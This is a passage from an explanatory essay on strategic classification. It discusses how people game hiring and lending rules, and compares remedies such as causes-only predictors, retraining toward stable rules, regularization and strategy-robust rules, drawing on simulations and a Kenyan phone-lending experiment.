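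The simulation is more extreme than what has happened on the site, where employers in 2024 still paid something for a tailored letter. It also relies on Spence's condition that able workers find effort easier, which Galdin and Silbert assumed in order to infer ability from workers' bids and the time they spent. But the simulation isolates the loss of the signal from everything else that language models changed, such as workers' own productivity.

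Overall hiring hasn't visibly changed, which is consistent with the simulation. The share of jobs filled falls by only 1.5 percent in the simulation, and a job counts as filled no matter how good the hired applicant is.

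## Predicting from causes only

Writing a tailored cover letter doesn't make an applicant better at the job, and such letters stopped predicting good work once software could write them. An obvious remedy is to base decision rules only on features that cause good work, such as training or experience. Applicants can then raise their scores only in ways that also make them better at the job.

### The argument from invariance

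In this argument, the world is a set of separate mechanisms, each described by an equation. One equation describes how a programmer's experience and other causes produce her skill, and another describes how much experience she gets. If she gets more experience because an employer rewards it, the second equation changes but the first doesn't. A model that has learned the first equation should therefore stay accurate.

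Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, list the assumptions that guarantee that a model using the causal coefficients, meaning the true effect of each cause, has the smallest possible worst-case error. The mechanism that produces the outcome must be the same in the old data and the new. The model's inputs must include all the direct causes of the outcome. And the new data must differ from the old only through interventions on the inputs, which can be of any size.

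In the hiring example, the harm came from the gap between the rule's slope, β, and the causal effect of contributions on skill, c. If everyone raises their contributions by S, the squared error increases by (β − c)²S². Unless β equals c, this increase has no upper limit as S grows.

The table compares the company's regression slope of 1/2 with the causal slope. It uses the same response as before, in which half the applicants add 40 contributions.

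| | Regression slope, before the rule | Regression slope, after | Causal slope, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A (c = 0) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Mixed case (c = 1/4) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| World B (c = 1/2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In World A, a model that uses only causes leaves out contributions and predicts average skill for everybody. In the mixed case, contributions are causal and are the model's only input, but the error of ordinary regression still doubles because its slope includes the influence of hidden causes. So the company can't just delete the non-causal features and fit a regression to the rest, because it also needs to know the size of the causal effect.

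The guarantee also applies only to the worst case. If the applicants who respond in World A each added fewer than 20 contributions, the old rule would still have a smaller error than guessing the average.

### Income and education in lending

Góis and colleagues apply the argument to a bank that wants to lend only to people who will repay. They treat income as a cause of repayment and education as a non-causal feature that predicts repayment only because an applicant's socioeconomic status, which the bank can't observe, affects both. Over some range of incomes, applicants from privileged backgrounds would repay and others with the same income would not, so income alone doesn't determine who repays. Everyone above this range repays, and nobody below it does.

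In the numerical example, incomes are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and half the applicants have the hidden advantage. These applicants repay if their income is at least −0.5, and the others repay if it is at least 0, so the ambiguous region runs from −0.5 to 0. The advantaged applicants also have one more unit of education on average. Raising either income or education by one unit costs 1, and a loan is worth 0.5, so nobody will raise either by more than 0.5 to get one.

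Suppose the bank ignores education and approves everyone with an income of at least 0. Applicants in the ambiguous region raise their income to 0, where everyone repays. Applicants below −0.5 are too far below 0 to try, and they would have defaulted, so the bank makes no errors in approving the first group and refusing the second.

The alternative in the table is the linear rule that would make the fewest errors if nobody responded. It uses both features.

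| | Income and education | Income only |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if nobody responds | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| Errors after applicants respond | 16.2% | 0% |
| Applicants approved after responding | 87.3% | 75.0% |
| Applicants approved who repay | 71.1% | 75.0% |

Nobody in this example gets more education to impress the bank, because the rule gives more weight to income, which is equally hard to change. The rule fails because it sets a lower income requirement for people with more education. Educated applicants who lack the hidden advantage raise their income just enough to meet that requirement, which isn't enough for them to repay.

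The general theorem is that a causes-only rule, with any number of causal features, reaches zero error once people are willing to move far enough to cross the widest part of the ambiguous region, a distance of 0.5 in the example. The same rule keeps working if people become willing to move further, so the bank doesn't need to know exactly how far they will go to get a loan. In the example, no linear rule beats the income-only rule once people are willing to move 1/3, although the income-only rule is still wrong in about 4 percent of cases at that distance.

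The theorem assumes that income and the hidden variable together determine repayment exactly, and that more income never makes anyone less likely to repay. It also assumes that some finite rise in income would be enough to make anyone in the ambiguous region repay. An applicant who would gamble away any amount of money violates that last assumption.

Góis and colleagues acknowledge that the rule works by being overly demanding. Half the applicants in the ambiguous region, or one in eight applicants overall, would have repaid without earning more. They have to raise their income only because the bank can't tell them apart from the other half.

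### Three parts of the error

If luck also affects repayment, no income guarantees repayment, and the theorem no longer applies. For this case, Góis and colleagues measure error by cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, averaged over applicants. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and a model that gives every applicant a 50 percent chance of repaying has an error of exactly 1 bit.

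The error after people respond can be split into three parts. Missing information is the loss that even the best model fitted to people's new behaviour would have because it lacks the hidden variable. Transfer error is the extra loss from using a model fitted to their old behaviour instead. Irreducible entropy is the uncertainty that would remain even if both the causal features and the hidden variable were known.

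Luck adds at most 1 bit to the error in predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and missing information adds at most the total uncertainty about the hidden variable, but transfer error has no upper limit. A model can assign a probability near 100 percent to an applicant repaying because people with her features used to repay. If she doesn't repay, the penalty grows without bound as that probability approaches 100 percent.

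A stricter bar for approval makes the transfer error worse if applicants can reach it by changing non-causal features. Applicants who respond change their features only enough to reach the bar, so the model gives each of them the lowest probability of repayment that the bank accepts. If only half of them repay and their features don't show which half, their transfer error is about 0.7 bits each when the bank requires a 90 percent chance of repayment, 2.3 bits at 99 percent and 4.0 bits at 99.9 percent.

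Under the assumptions of Góis and colleagues, a causes-only model has no transfer error, because income has the same relation to repayment before and after people respond. But the model usually has more missing information, because it leaves out education, which gives some clue to the hidden variable even after people begin to manipulate their education.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. For the causes-only model, missing information and entropy add up to at most 1 bit, which is also the error from giving everyone a 50 percent chance. The guarantee therefore rules out a disaster, but the model could still be useless. The other model's danger also depends on how error is measured, because a bank that counts wrong decisions can't be wrong more than 100 percent of the time.

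Avoiding transfer error also requires that the hidden variable not affect income. In the causal graph, socioeconomic status influences education and repayment but not income, which is implausible for real borrowers. If people from privileged backgrounds earn more, the model overestimates how much a second job improves an applicant's chance of repaying, as in the mixed case of the hiring example. The zero-error theorem still holds, because everyone above the cut-off repays whatever their background.

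### What the simulations add

Góis and colleagues simulated applicants with one causal and one non-causal feature, then searched a grid of linear rules for the one that made the fewest errors after applicants responded to it. Ordinary training methods can't do this, because each change to the rule also changes the data. As applicants became willing to change their features more, the best rule gave less and less weight to the non-causal feature, and finally none.

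They also designed rules for one level of effort and tested them at another. When applicants tried harder than the designers had expected, the rules that used both features made more errors, while the rules that used only causes stayed accurate. This is probably the best practical argument for using only causes, since a real bank has to guess how hard applicants will try.

The results depended heavily on which feature was easier to change. When the non-causal feature was much easier to change, the model that used both features did far worse than the causes-only model. When the causal feature was much easier to change, people mostly left the non-causal one alone, and the model that used both did slightly better. A non-causal feature can therefore be worth keeping if it is hard to change.

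Another test used incomes and ages from a real credit dataset, with age as the non-causal feature, and simulated the hidden variable and repayment. The results were similar, but the simulated applicants could change their age. In all these tests, the outcomes came from the causal graph that the theory assumes, so the tests check the mathematics but not whether real lending fits the graph.

### Whether applicants gain

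A stricter rule can make the bank more accurate but leave its applicants worse off. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this harm by the social burden, the minimum that people with good outcomes would have to spend, on average, to be accepted.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying, and applicants can make their records look up to 20 percentage points better than they are. If the bank raises its cutoff to 70 percent, it accepts the same people it would if nobody could manipulate their records, but applicants whose real chance is between 50 and 70 percent have to spend money or effort on looking better. Milli and colleagues prove that when people's responses don't affect outcomes, any rule that predicts more accurately after people respond than a rule that ignores those responses also imposes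 a larger social burden.

The burden can also be unequal. If two groups are otherwise alike but one finds it twice as hard to change its features, its burden is twice as large, and the gap widens whenever the bank raises its cut-off. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the cut-off therefore increased the burden more for black borrowers, assuming that each extra point is equally hard for everyone to gain.

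Góis and colleagues show that applicants can gain when the features do affect the outcome. In the short run they still lose, because a bank that anticipates their responses approves fewer of them. But an approved borrower who defaults may lose her home. If the harm from a default is greater than 0.43, applicants in the lending example are better off on average under the income-only rule. Since the loan itself is worth 0.5, they can be better off under this rule even when borrowers who default still gain slightly overall.

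The reason is that many people improve instead of defaulting. Under the rule that uses both features, 16.2 percent of applicants get a loan and default. Under the income-only rule, 10.1 percent of applicants earn enough to repay instead, and the other 6.1 percent don't get a loan.

The averages don't show another group, the 6.4 percent of applicants who have the hidden advantage but an income below −0.5. The more lenient rule would lead them to raise their income far enough to repay. The cut-off at 0 is out of their reach, so they don't try, and the bank refuses them. These refusals count as correct because the applicants would default without the higher income. A rule with no errors can therefore discourage people who would have become good borrowers under another rule.

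### Knowing which features are causes

To do any of this, the bank must know which features are causes, and it generally can't learn that from records alone. Nastl and Hardt ran three standard cause-finding algorithms on real datasets. The algorithms found any causes in only 1 of 6, 4 of 14 and 1 of 14 tasks, respectively. One algorithm listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, which reverses cause and effect.

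Nastl and Hardt relied mainly on published research and expert advice instead. Of the 23 features available for predicting whether an American had a high income, they were confident that only 4 were causes: age, sex, race and place of birth. Because people can't change these features, they can't game the prediction, but they also can't earn a better one. An employer or lender who used only these features would be ranking people by race and sex.

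They classed education as only "arguably causal", because schooling raises income but families also need money to pay for schooling. The lending example is also in doubt, because if education raises income, it is an indirect cause of repayment, and a bank that rewards it may produce better borrowers.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) models such indirect effects in lending. As with the GitHub profiles, recourse advice that ignores causation can encourage gaming and then stop working once the lender refits its model. The paper's method uses the causal graph to calculate how changing each feature affects the other features and the outcome, and accounts for these effects when fitting the model. It does not need to discard the non-causal features.

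The researchers tested the method on a partly simulated loan dataset and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. In one version of the loan test, applicants couldn't change their savings directly, but their savings still changed substantially because other features changed. A lender that looked only at direct effects would have missed this change.

Avasarala and colleagues calculated all the responses, so nobody in either dataset received or followed any advice. They also assumed the causal graph was known and estimated the strength of each arrow by ordinary regression. These estimates are correct only if no hidden causes distort the associations, so the method requires knowledge that lenders usually lack. They leave uncertainty about the graph for future work.

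### A cause and its record

Even a lender who knows the true causes sees only records of them. Repayment depends on an applicant's actual income X, but the bank's model uses her reported income,

R := X + M,

where M is the amount by which she misstates it. Raising M raises R and leaves repayment unchanged. Reported income is therefore a non-causal feature, although the income it describes is a cause.

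In the lending example, suppose that overstating income by one unit costs as much as earning one unit more, and that everyone in the ambiguous region chooses to overstate it. The income-only rule is then wrong in 12.5 percent of cases instead of none. The error rate is the same as if nobody had responded, but the bank now lends to people who default instead of refusing people who would have repaid. If overstating income costs half as much as earning it, every applicant can reach the cut-off, so the bank lends to all of them and 37.5 percent default.

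So a causes-only rule protects the bank only if faking the record is harder than changing what it describes. Choosing causal features therefore doesn't replace checking the records. A bank can check income against payslips or tax returns. In hiring, World B turned into World A for any applicant who used a script, and an employer could prevent this by reading some of the code.

Records can also become unreliable without any dishonesty. Nastl and Hardt describe models that researchers trained on an American hospital's records from 2001 and 2002 and then tested on later years. The models became much less accurate in 2008, although the causes of illness had not changed, because the hospital changed its computer system and therefore how it recorded measurements. Accuracy fell much less when the researchers grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity.

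Measurement error also weakens the case for discarding non-causal features. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, a 2020 paper on text classification, shows that a model gives weight to non-causal features when the causal ones are measured with error. This is sensible for prediction. If a bank has only a rough figure for an applicant's income, it can use the rent she pays to improve its estimate. It would lose that information if it used only causes.

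### The price of discarding signals

Nastl and Hardt measured how much accuracy a model loses when it uses only causes. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and divided the data for each task into groups such as regions or schools. They trained models on some groups and tested them on others. They compared models that used all the features with models that used only the clear causes and models that used both the clear and the arguable causes. The main comparison involved about 42,000 trained models.

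In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features were the most accurate on the new groups, within the margin of error. In 7 tasks, the models based on clear causes did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone. Using only causes also didn't make accuracy more stable. In 7 tasks, models with all the features lost significantly less accuracy than causes-only models when applied to a new group. Causes-only models lost less in only one task, where they predicted the same outcome for everybody.

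Adding even effects of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy on the new groups in all five tasks that included such features. Eight tasks were suitable for methods that look for relations that stay the same across groups, but these methods did not beat ordinary models trained on the clear and arguable causes in any of the eight.

Part of the explanation is that the causes-only models used very few features. The model for predicting deaths in hospital, for example, used 5 out of 7,491. Nastl and Hardt also checked whether their classification of features explained the results, by removing or adding one feature at a time and by testing 500 random sets of features for each task. The results hardly changed, except in a task about an online learning tool, where accuracy improved when they removed a feature that was clearly a cause.

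None of these shifts came from people changing their features to get a better prediction. The income models, for instance, were trained on the rest of the United States and tested on New England, and the models of hospital deaths were tested on patients with a different kind of insurance. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the non-causal features would have stayed useful if people had gained from changing them.

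Nastl and Hardt's suggested explanation would not apply to gaming. They point out that if groups differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best model for one group is also the best for the others. But gaming a non-causal feature changes how likely a good outcome is for people with given features.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the tests had not met the conditions of the theory. In the three tasks with the largest gaps in accuracy, they found that many of the supposed causes had the least stable relation to the outcome. Birthplace and race, for example, related to income very differently in different places, while many non-causal features had almost the same relation everywhere. They concluded that the classification of the features was wrong or that there were hidden causes.

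This is a good defence of the theory but not of the remedy. Nastl and Hardt consulted the research on well-studied outcomes such as income and diabetes. If they still could not find features with a stable relation to the outcome, a company with a few thousand job applications is unlikely to do better.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which using only causes does work. The outcome was the sum of a causal feature, a group of non-causal features multiplied by a strength s, and noise. They trained the models on data with s = 1. The model with all the features predicted best when s was still 1 in the test data, but the causes-only model predicted best when s was −1, which reversed the relationship between the non-causal features and the outcome.

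If the causal and non-causal features are unrelated, dropping the non-causal features is better than keeping the old weights only if those features have lost more than half their strength. When they retain a fraction s of their strength, keeping the old weights adds an error proportional to (1 − s)², and dropping the features adds one proportional to s², which is smaller only if s is below 1/2.

The same test works in World A once the company has corrected its intercept. When half the applicants add 40 contributions, the slope for predicting skill falls to a third of its old value, so ignoring contributions is better than keeping the old rule. If they add only 20, the slope falls to two thirds, and the old rule is better, with an error of 0.75 instead of 1.0. In both cases the company could do better still by giving contributions a lower weight than the old rule does.

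## Retraining the model or anticipating the response

The right weight for a signal depends on how people will respond to that weight. The company can search for it by trial and error, publishing a rule, seeing what applicants do, refitting the model and repeating. Or it can work out the response beforehand and choose a strategy-robust rule, which fits the behaviour the rule will cause instead of past behaviour. Both approaches can use a signal such as contributions in World A, which a causes-only rule has to ignore.

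### A game in which the rule-maker moves first

Hardt and colleagues described the second approach as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. The Contestant reads it and changes her features if she gains more from acceptance than she loses by changing them. The Jury wants its decision to be right for the features she started with, so it treats every change as gaming. It can't alter the rule after she responds, so it has to anticipate her best response when choosing the rule. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower reacts to it.

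Finding the Jury's best rule can be very hard, because each change to the rule changes everybody's best response. Hardt and colleagues proved that for arbitrary costs even a nearly best rule is NP-hard to find, which means that no known method is fast in all large cases. But they found a fast method for costs of the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, v(x′) − u(x)},

where v(x′) is how difficult the new features are to reach and u(x) is how far the person's starting features already take her. Since getting accepted is worth 2 in their model, a person gets in if any accepted set of features has a difficulty below u(x) + 2. Only the easiest accepted features matter. However many features there are, the Jury just has to choose one number, the lowest difficulty it will accept. The bank that raised its cut-off from 50 to 70 percent, because applicants could make their records look 20 points better, was making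 this kind of choice.

### Stable rules and the best rule

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proposed performative prediction, a more general framework for any setting where predictions affect the outcomes they predict. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that involve no gaming. A navigation app predicts a traffic jam, drivers avoid the road, and the jam never forms. A model predicts that certain people will stay unemployed, a job centre offers them training, and the training helps them find work.

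Let θ be a rule, D(θ) the population after people have responded to it, and R(D, θ) the average error of the rule θ on a population D. Someone who retrains a model takes the population produced by the old rule and picks the new rule with the smallest error on it:

θ_new minimises R(D(θ_old), θ_new).

A rule is stable if retraining it on the population it has produced leaves it unchanged. It then has the smallest error of any rule on that population. The best rule minimises R(D(θ), θ), the error of rule θ on the population D(θ) that it produces. A stable rule need not be the best one, because a different rule would produce a different population and could have a smaller error there.

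World A shows the difference. If the rule has slope b, half the applicants raise their count by 8b and the other half do nothing. The variance of the count becomes 2 + 16b², while its covariance with skill stays at 1, so retraining gives

new slope = 1/(2 + 16b²).

Suppose that the company always resets the intercept so that its predictions are right on average. Its error after people respond is then

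1 − 2b + 2b² + 16b⁴.

The last term is the damage from unequal shifts. The table shows the results as the company retrains on each new group of applicants, starting from the old slope of 1/2. The expected error is each new rule's error on the data used to fit it.

| Rule | Slope | Expected error | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.500 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Second | 0.167 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
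| Third | 0.409 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Fourth | 0.214 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Fifth | 0.366 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Stable | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.705 |

The company keeps overcorrecting. Under the first rule, many applicants add contributions, so the count predicts skill poorly and the company cuts the count's weight. The next applicants have little reason to add any, so the count becomes informative again and the company raises the weight too far. The swings shrink slowly, and near the end each round removes only about 18 percent of the remaining distance to the stable slope.

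The best slope is 0.25, with an error of 0.6875. Ignoring contributions would give an error of 1.0, so the stable rule achieves most of the possible reduction in error. It falls short of the best rule because retraining treats people's behaviour as fixed. Lowering the slope slightly from its stable value hardly changes the fit to the current applicants, but it gives the next ones less reason to add contributions.

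A company using the best rule, a slope of 0.25, will have a reason to abandon it. Once applicants have responded to that slope, the company can see from the data that a slope of 1/3 would have predicted their skill better, with an error of 0.667. If it switches to 1/3, applicants respond more strongly and its error rises to 0.753. *Improving Information* (Frankel and Kartik) points out that a search engine or a government programme may be able to commit to a rule that puts too little weight on the data, but a competitive market settles on the rule that predicts best after people have responded. Any small employer could use a slope of 1/3 without noticeably affecting how programmers behave. If all employers reason this way, they end up at the stable rule, with larger errors than the best rule would have given them.

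Retraining may also never settle. In World A, this happens if the applicants who respond have a g above about 11.3 instead of 8. With a g of 16, the slope eventually alternates between 0.43 and 0.07, and every second rule has an error of 2.63. The best slope for that g is 0.17, with an error of 0.77.

These calculations assume that each round brings new applicants who haven't added contributions to their profiles. If the same programmers apply again, their profiles still include the contributions they added last time. Rodemann and colleagues allow for this by letting the new population depend on the previous one as well as on the rule. They also consider an institution that tests a model on a sample, such as drivers in one city, before using it everywhere. In the worst case, people in the sample respond in ways that make the predictions look right, but responses elsewhere make them wrong.

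They prove upper limits on the error without assuming that anyone calculates a best response. The limits depend partly on the share of people in the sample who respond, which an app could measure by counting the drivers who change route. With German unemployment records, the limit became looser as the job centre assigned more people to training, so an institution that changes people's behaviour more can be less certain about what it infers from its data.

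### A simulation that gets worse before it gets better

World A has one signal, so retraining can only change how much weight that signal gets. With several signals, a company may move weight from a signal people have already gamed to one they haven't yet had a reason to game.

This happened when Björkegren and colleagues added retraining to their three-feature simulation. In the latest version of the simulation, ordinary regression has a squared error of 0.25 on people's original behaviour and 4,198 once they respond. Retraining moved most of the weight to the two features that had almost none in the first model. The retrained model's error was 1.9 on the data used to fit it, but 1,491 after people responded to it.

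When retraining used only the latest round of data, the rules kept alternating, and after a thousand rounds they still had errors of 8,401 and 1,101. When it used all the data collected so far, the error fell to 10.1 for the third rule and 8.6 for the fourth, and settled at 7.19. The strategy-robust rule had an error of 6.86 from the start.

Guessing the average for everyone would give an error of about 10 under the simulation's parameters. The first two rules therefore did far worse than guessing, and the third did no better. Even the strategy-robust rule reduced that error by only about a third. It also had an error of 7.27 on people's original behaviour, so an analyst who compared it with ordinary regression on old records would choose the regression.

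A lender might not survive two rounds of bad predictions, though a website that ranks videos perhaps could. Retraining also has to wait until outcomes are known. Björkegren and colleagues note that a social media platform may need years to discover that foreign actors have gamed its ranking algorithm.

### What ridge and lasso penalties do

Statisticians often shrink a model's weights for a different reason, to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values, and often sets some weights to exactly zero. Smaller weights also give people less reason to game a rule, so these penalties might already offer some protection.

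Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, worked out how much. They assume that the old data are free of manipulation, and that everyone finds a given feature equally easy to change. If changing a feature by a costs ca²/2, a person facing a weight β changes it by β/c, which raises her prediction by β²/c. Adding up the features, every prediction is too high by

(sum of squared weights)/c.

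This is the sum of the squared weights, which ridge limits, divided by c. Lasso corresponds to the case where people can easily change each feature by up to one unit but effectively no further. Everyone then changes each feature by one unit in the direction that raises their prediction, however small its weight, and predictions are too high by the sum of the absolute weights, which lasso limits.

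A tighter penalty therefore reduces this bias, but a statistician who knows the costs can remove it directly. Under the costs just described, everyone moves equally far, so the statistician only needs to lower the intercept, not change the slopes. This matches the version of World A in which all applicants have the same g.

The slopes do need correcting when the cost of changing a feature depends on the percentage change, as it may for a firm that inflates its accounts. Suppose that a person facing a weight β raises her feature by a fraction β/c. With c = 1, a new weight β reproduces the effect of an old weight of 0.5 if β(1 + β) = 0.5, which gives β ≈ 0.366. Everyone then inflates the feature by 36.6 percent, and the prediction is correct again because 0.366 × 1.366 ≈ 0.5. But a negative weight, such as one on debts, may be impossible to correct. Making the weight more negative leads people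 to hide more of their debts, and with c = 1 no negative weight can lower the prediction by more than an old weight of −0.25 did.

Hennessy and Goodhart also show that statisticians choose smaller penalties than would be best for society. Predictions can be accurate after the correction, but people still put effort into manipulation that gains them nothing. In World A with g = 4 for everybody, the company's slope of 1/2 gives an error of 0.5, and each applicant puts in 0.5 of effort. Halving the slope would raise the error to 0.625 and lower the effort to 0.125. A planner who counted error and effort equally would prefer the smaller slope, but a company that cares only about error would not.

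Averaging several models also reduces the effort people put into manipulation. If two models each give a weight of 0.5 to a different feature, their average gives 0.25 to each, and people put half as much effort into manipulation.

Standard penalties can also be wrong for accuracy when people differ in how easily they respond. In the original World A, a ridge penalty of 2b² would produce exactly the best slope, 0.25. But analysts usually set the penalty by testing predictions on held-out records. With one feature and thousands of past programmers, they would choose almost no penalty, because there is hardly any overfitting to prevent.

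Ordinary penalties also don't depend on how easily people can change each feature. In another simulation, Björkegren and colleagues gave lasso a predictive feature that was easy to change and a slightly less predictive one that was harder to change. As the penalty grew, lasso first dropped the feature that was harder to change.

### The experiment in Kenya

Many digital lenders in Kenya base their decisions on how applicants use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build an app that imitated these lenders and installed it on participants' phones. It recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Because financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, the app instead paid people according to characteristics it predicted from their phone use, such as income or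 performance on an intelligence test.

In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, which let the researchers observe their ordinary behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered them a randomly chosen amount for a randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Because the offers were random, the resulting differences in behaviour measure the causal effect of the rewards.

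The researchers estimated that a reward of one cent per action would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week but make only two more calls. Incoming calls were harder to increase than outgoing ones. People with advanced technical skills changed their behaviour 9 percent more easily than others, but most of the differences between people could not be explained this way. The latest estimate is that someone at the 90th percentile finds manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th, down from 2.5 times in the 2020 version of the study.

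The researchers then fitted two kinds of rule, each with at most three features. They fitted the standard rules to ordinary behaviour using lasso. For the strategy-robust rules, they calculated how each person would respond to each candidate rule and chose the one with the smallest error after those responses. Björkegren and colleagues report these two rules for predicting income.

| Payment per action, in US cents | Lasso | Strategy-robust |
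|---|---|---|
| Text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |
| Call made | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The strategy-robust rule relies much less on texts, which are easy to change, and keeps most of the weight on calls.

In the last stage, the app offered people payments, such as up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as high earners. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the exact formula and a calculator with sliders that showed how much they would be paid. The table pools results for all the characteristics the researchers tested. The error is the root mean squared difference between what the app paid people and what it would have paid them based on their true characteristics.

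| | Lasso | Strategy-robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Secret rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed rule, as the model predicted | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Disclosed rule, actual result | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Once people knew the formula, the strategy-robust rules had an error 11 percent lower than the standard ones, a statistically significant difference. Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23 percent. Björkegren and colleagues report an increase of 9.3 percent for the strategy-robust rules, but they measure it from the error of the secret standard rules. That comparison suits a lender that now uses a secret standard rule and is considering switching to a strategy-robust rule and disclosing it. The error of the strategy-robust rules was about 11 percent higher when they were disclosed than when they were secret.

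When the rules were disclosed, the model predicted the error of the strategy-robust rules well but greatly overestimated the error of the standard ones. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method works by avoiding rules that are prone to manipulation, not by forecasting exactly how much people will manipulate them, and that rough estimates of how hard it is for people to change their behavior may be good enough.

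The advantage may be smaller in other settings. The researchers chose which characteristics to predict partly because the two methods produced sufficiently different rules for them, which favours cases where manipulation matters. For income alone, the error was $3.48 with the disclosed strategy-robust rule and $3.68 with the standard one, but with fewer than 100 observations for each, the difference could easily be due to chance. Phone use also predicted income and intelligence poorly, with ten behaviours together explaining less than 3 percent of the variation in either. Paying everyone the same amount would have been only slightly less accurate for these two characteristics, and people could not have gamed it.

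A much simpler remedy might have worked nearly as well for income. Björkegren and colleagues used their model to predict what would happen if lasso could choose only from the half of the behaviours that were hardest to change. For the disclosed income rule, the predicted improvement was about 96 percent of that from the strategy-robust method. For intelligence, the model predicted no improvement over ordinary lasso, and a slight one from the strategy-robust rule. The researchers did not test these predictions on participants. The simpler remedy still requires knowing which behaviours are hard to change.

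Asking people to guess how others will respond is one alternative to an experiment. Thirteen experts and 158 online workers guessed how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. Their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental estimates. Even so, a rule based on the guesses achieved about 80 percent of the predicted improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

The researchers also used the model to simulate repeated retraining with the Kenyan data. The retrained rules came close to the strategy-robust ones after about four rounds and then got worse. The rules for predicting intelligence eventually did worse than the first one.

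### Keeping the rule secret

The Kenyan results could equally support keeping the rules secret. When the standard rules were secret, their error was only 3 percent higher than it would have been with ordinary behaviour, and lower than that of either kind of rule after disclosure. People who didn't know the formula often guessed wrong. Björkegren and colleagues found that 39 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75 percent among people who had seen the formula.

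But the experiment's conditions favoured secrecy. Each offer lasted a week, the most anyone could earn was about $10, and nobody who had seen the formula for a characteristic later received a secret offer for it. Real borrowers have longer to learn and more to gain. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months. He worked out the algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

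A rule that only some people know can be worse than one that everybody knows. Suppose that all applicants in World A could add contributions equally easily, with g = 8, but only some of them know that the company's slope is 1/2. Those who know add 40 contributions and the rest add none. If a share p of applicants know, and the company resets its intercept, its error is

0.5 + 4p(1 − p).

The error is 0.5 when nobody knows the rule, 0.86 when a tenth of applicants know it and 1.5 when half of them do. It then falls, returning to 0.5 when everyone knows, because all applicants have moved equally far. Publishing the rule would therefore restore its accuracy, but every applicant would waste effort on contributions. In Kenya, disclosure made predictions worse because people also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour.

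Uncertainty doesn't necessarily weaken people's response. An applicant who thinks a unit of contributions is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 in salary has the same best response as one who knows it is worth 0.5. The uncertainty itself discourages her only if she dislikes risk. A company could exploit that dislike by being vague about its criteria, but people would then not know how it judges them, as Björkegren and colleagues point out. In Europe, data protection law also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

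### What the company has to know

A rule can be strategy-robust even if contributions have no effect on skill, but to design one, the company needs to know the causal effect of its rule on applicants' behaviour. It can't learn this from records that predate the rule, because nobody in them was responding to it.

Anticipating the response accurately requires knowing how it varies between people, as well as its average. If the company knew that applicants had an average g of 4 but wrongly assumed that they were all alike, it would apply the correction for uniform costs, lowering the intercept and keeping the slope at 1/2. Its error would be 1.5. In the Kenyan experiment, Björkegren and colleagues' model also did poorly when they removed the unexplained differences between people. It became about as poor at predicting which disclosed rules would do well as the assumption that nobody responds.

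However, even a rough idea of these differences helps a lot. If the company knows that half the applicants respond but thinks their g is 16 when it is actually 8, it chooses a slope of 0.17 and has an error of 0.73. If it thinks their g is 4, it chooses a slope of 0.34 and has an error of 0.77. Both errors are close to the best possible error of 0.69.

Accuracy also depends on whether the people who respond most are the ones the company wants. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule with one easily changed feature. When people with higher outcomes found the feature easier to change, the squared error of ordinary regression fell from 24.6 to 20.5 after people responded. The strategy-robust method used the extra information from these responses and reduced the error to 10.4. When people with higher outcomes found the feature harder to change, the error of ordinary regression rose to 80.1,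 while the strategy-robust method kept it to 29.5 by giving the feature much less weight.

The method also assumes that changing a feature does not affect the outcome. In the 2020 version of their study, Björkegren and colleagues explicitly set aside behaviours that do affect the outcome. If the company is in World B but corrects its rule as if it were in World A, it lowers the slope to 0.25. Its error is then 0.69 instead of 0.5, and applicants have less reason to contribute, so mean skill rises by 0.5 instead of 1. A company that retrained instead would avoid this mistake, because the slope stays at 0.5 in World B.

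## Measuring causal effects from people's responses

The company would avoid that mistake if it knew which world it was in. It can't learn this from old records, but it can by randomly assigning different salary rules to new applicants. Suppose it tosses a coin for each applicant. If the coin lands heads, her salary does not depend on her contributions (a slope of 0), and if it lands tails, her salary follows the usual slope of 0.5. The company tells her which rule she faces, gives her time to respond, and later measures her skill regardless of her score.

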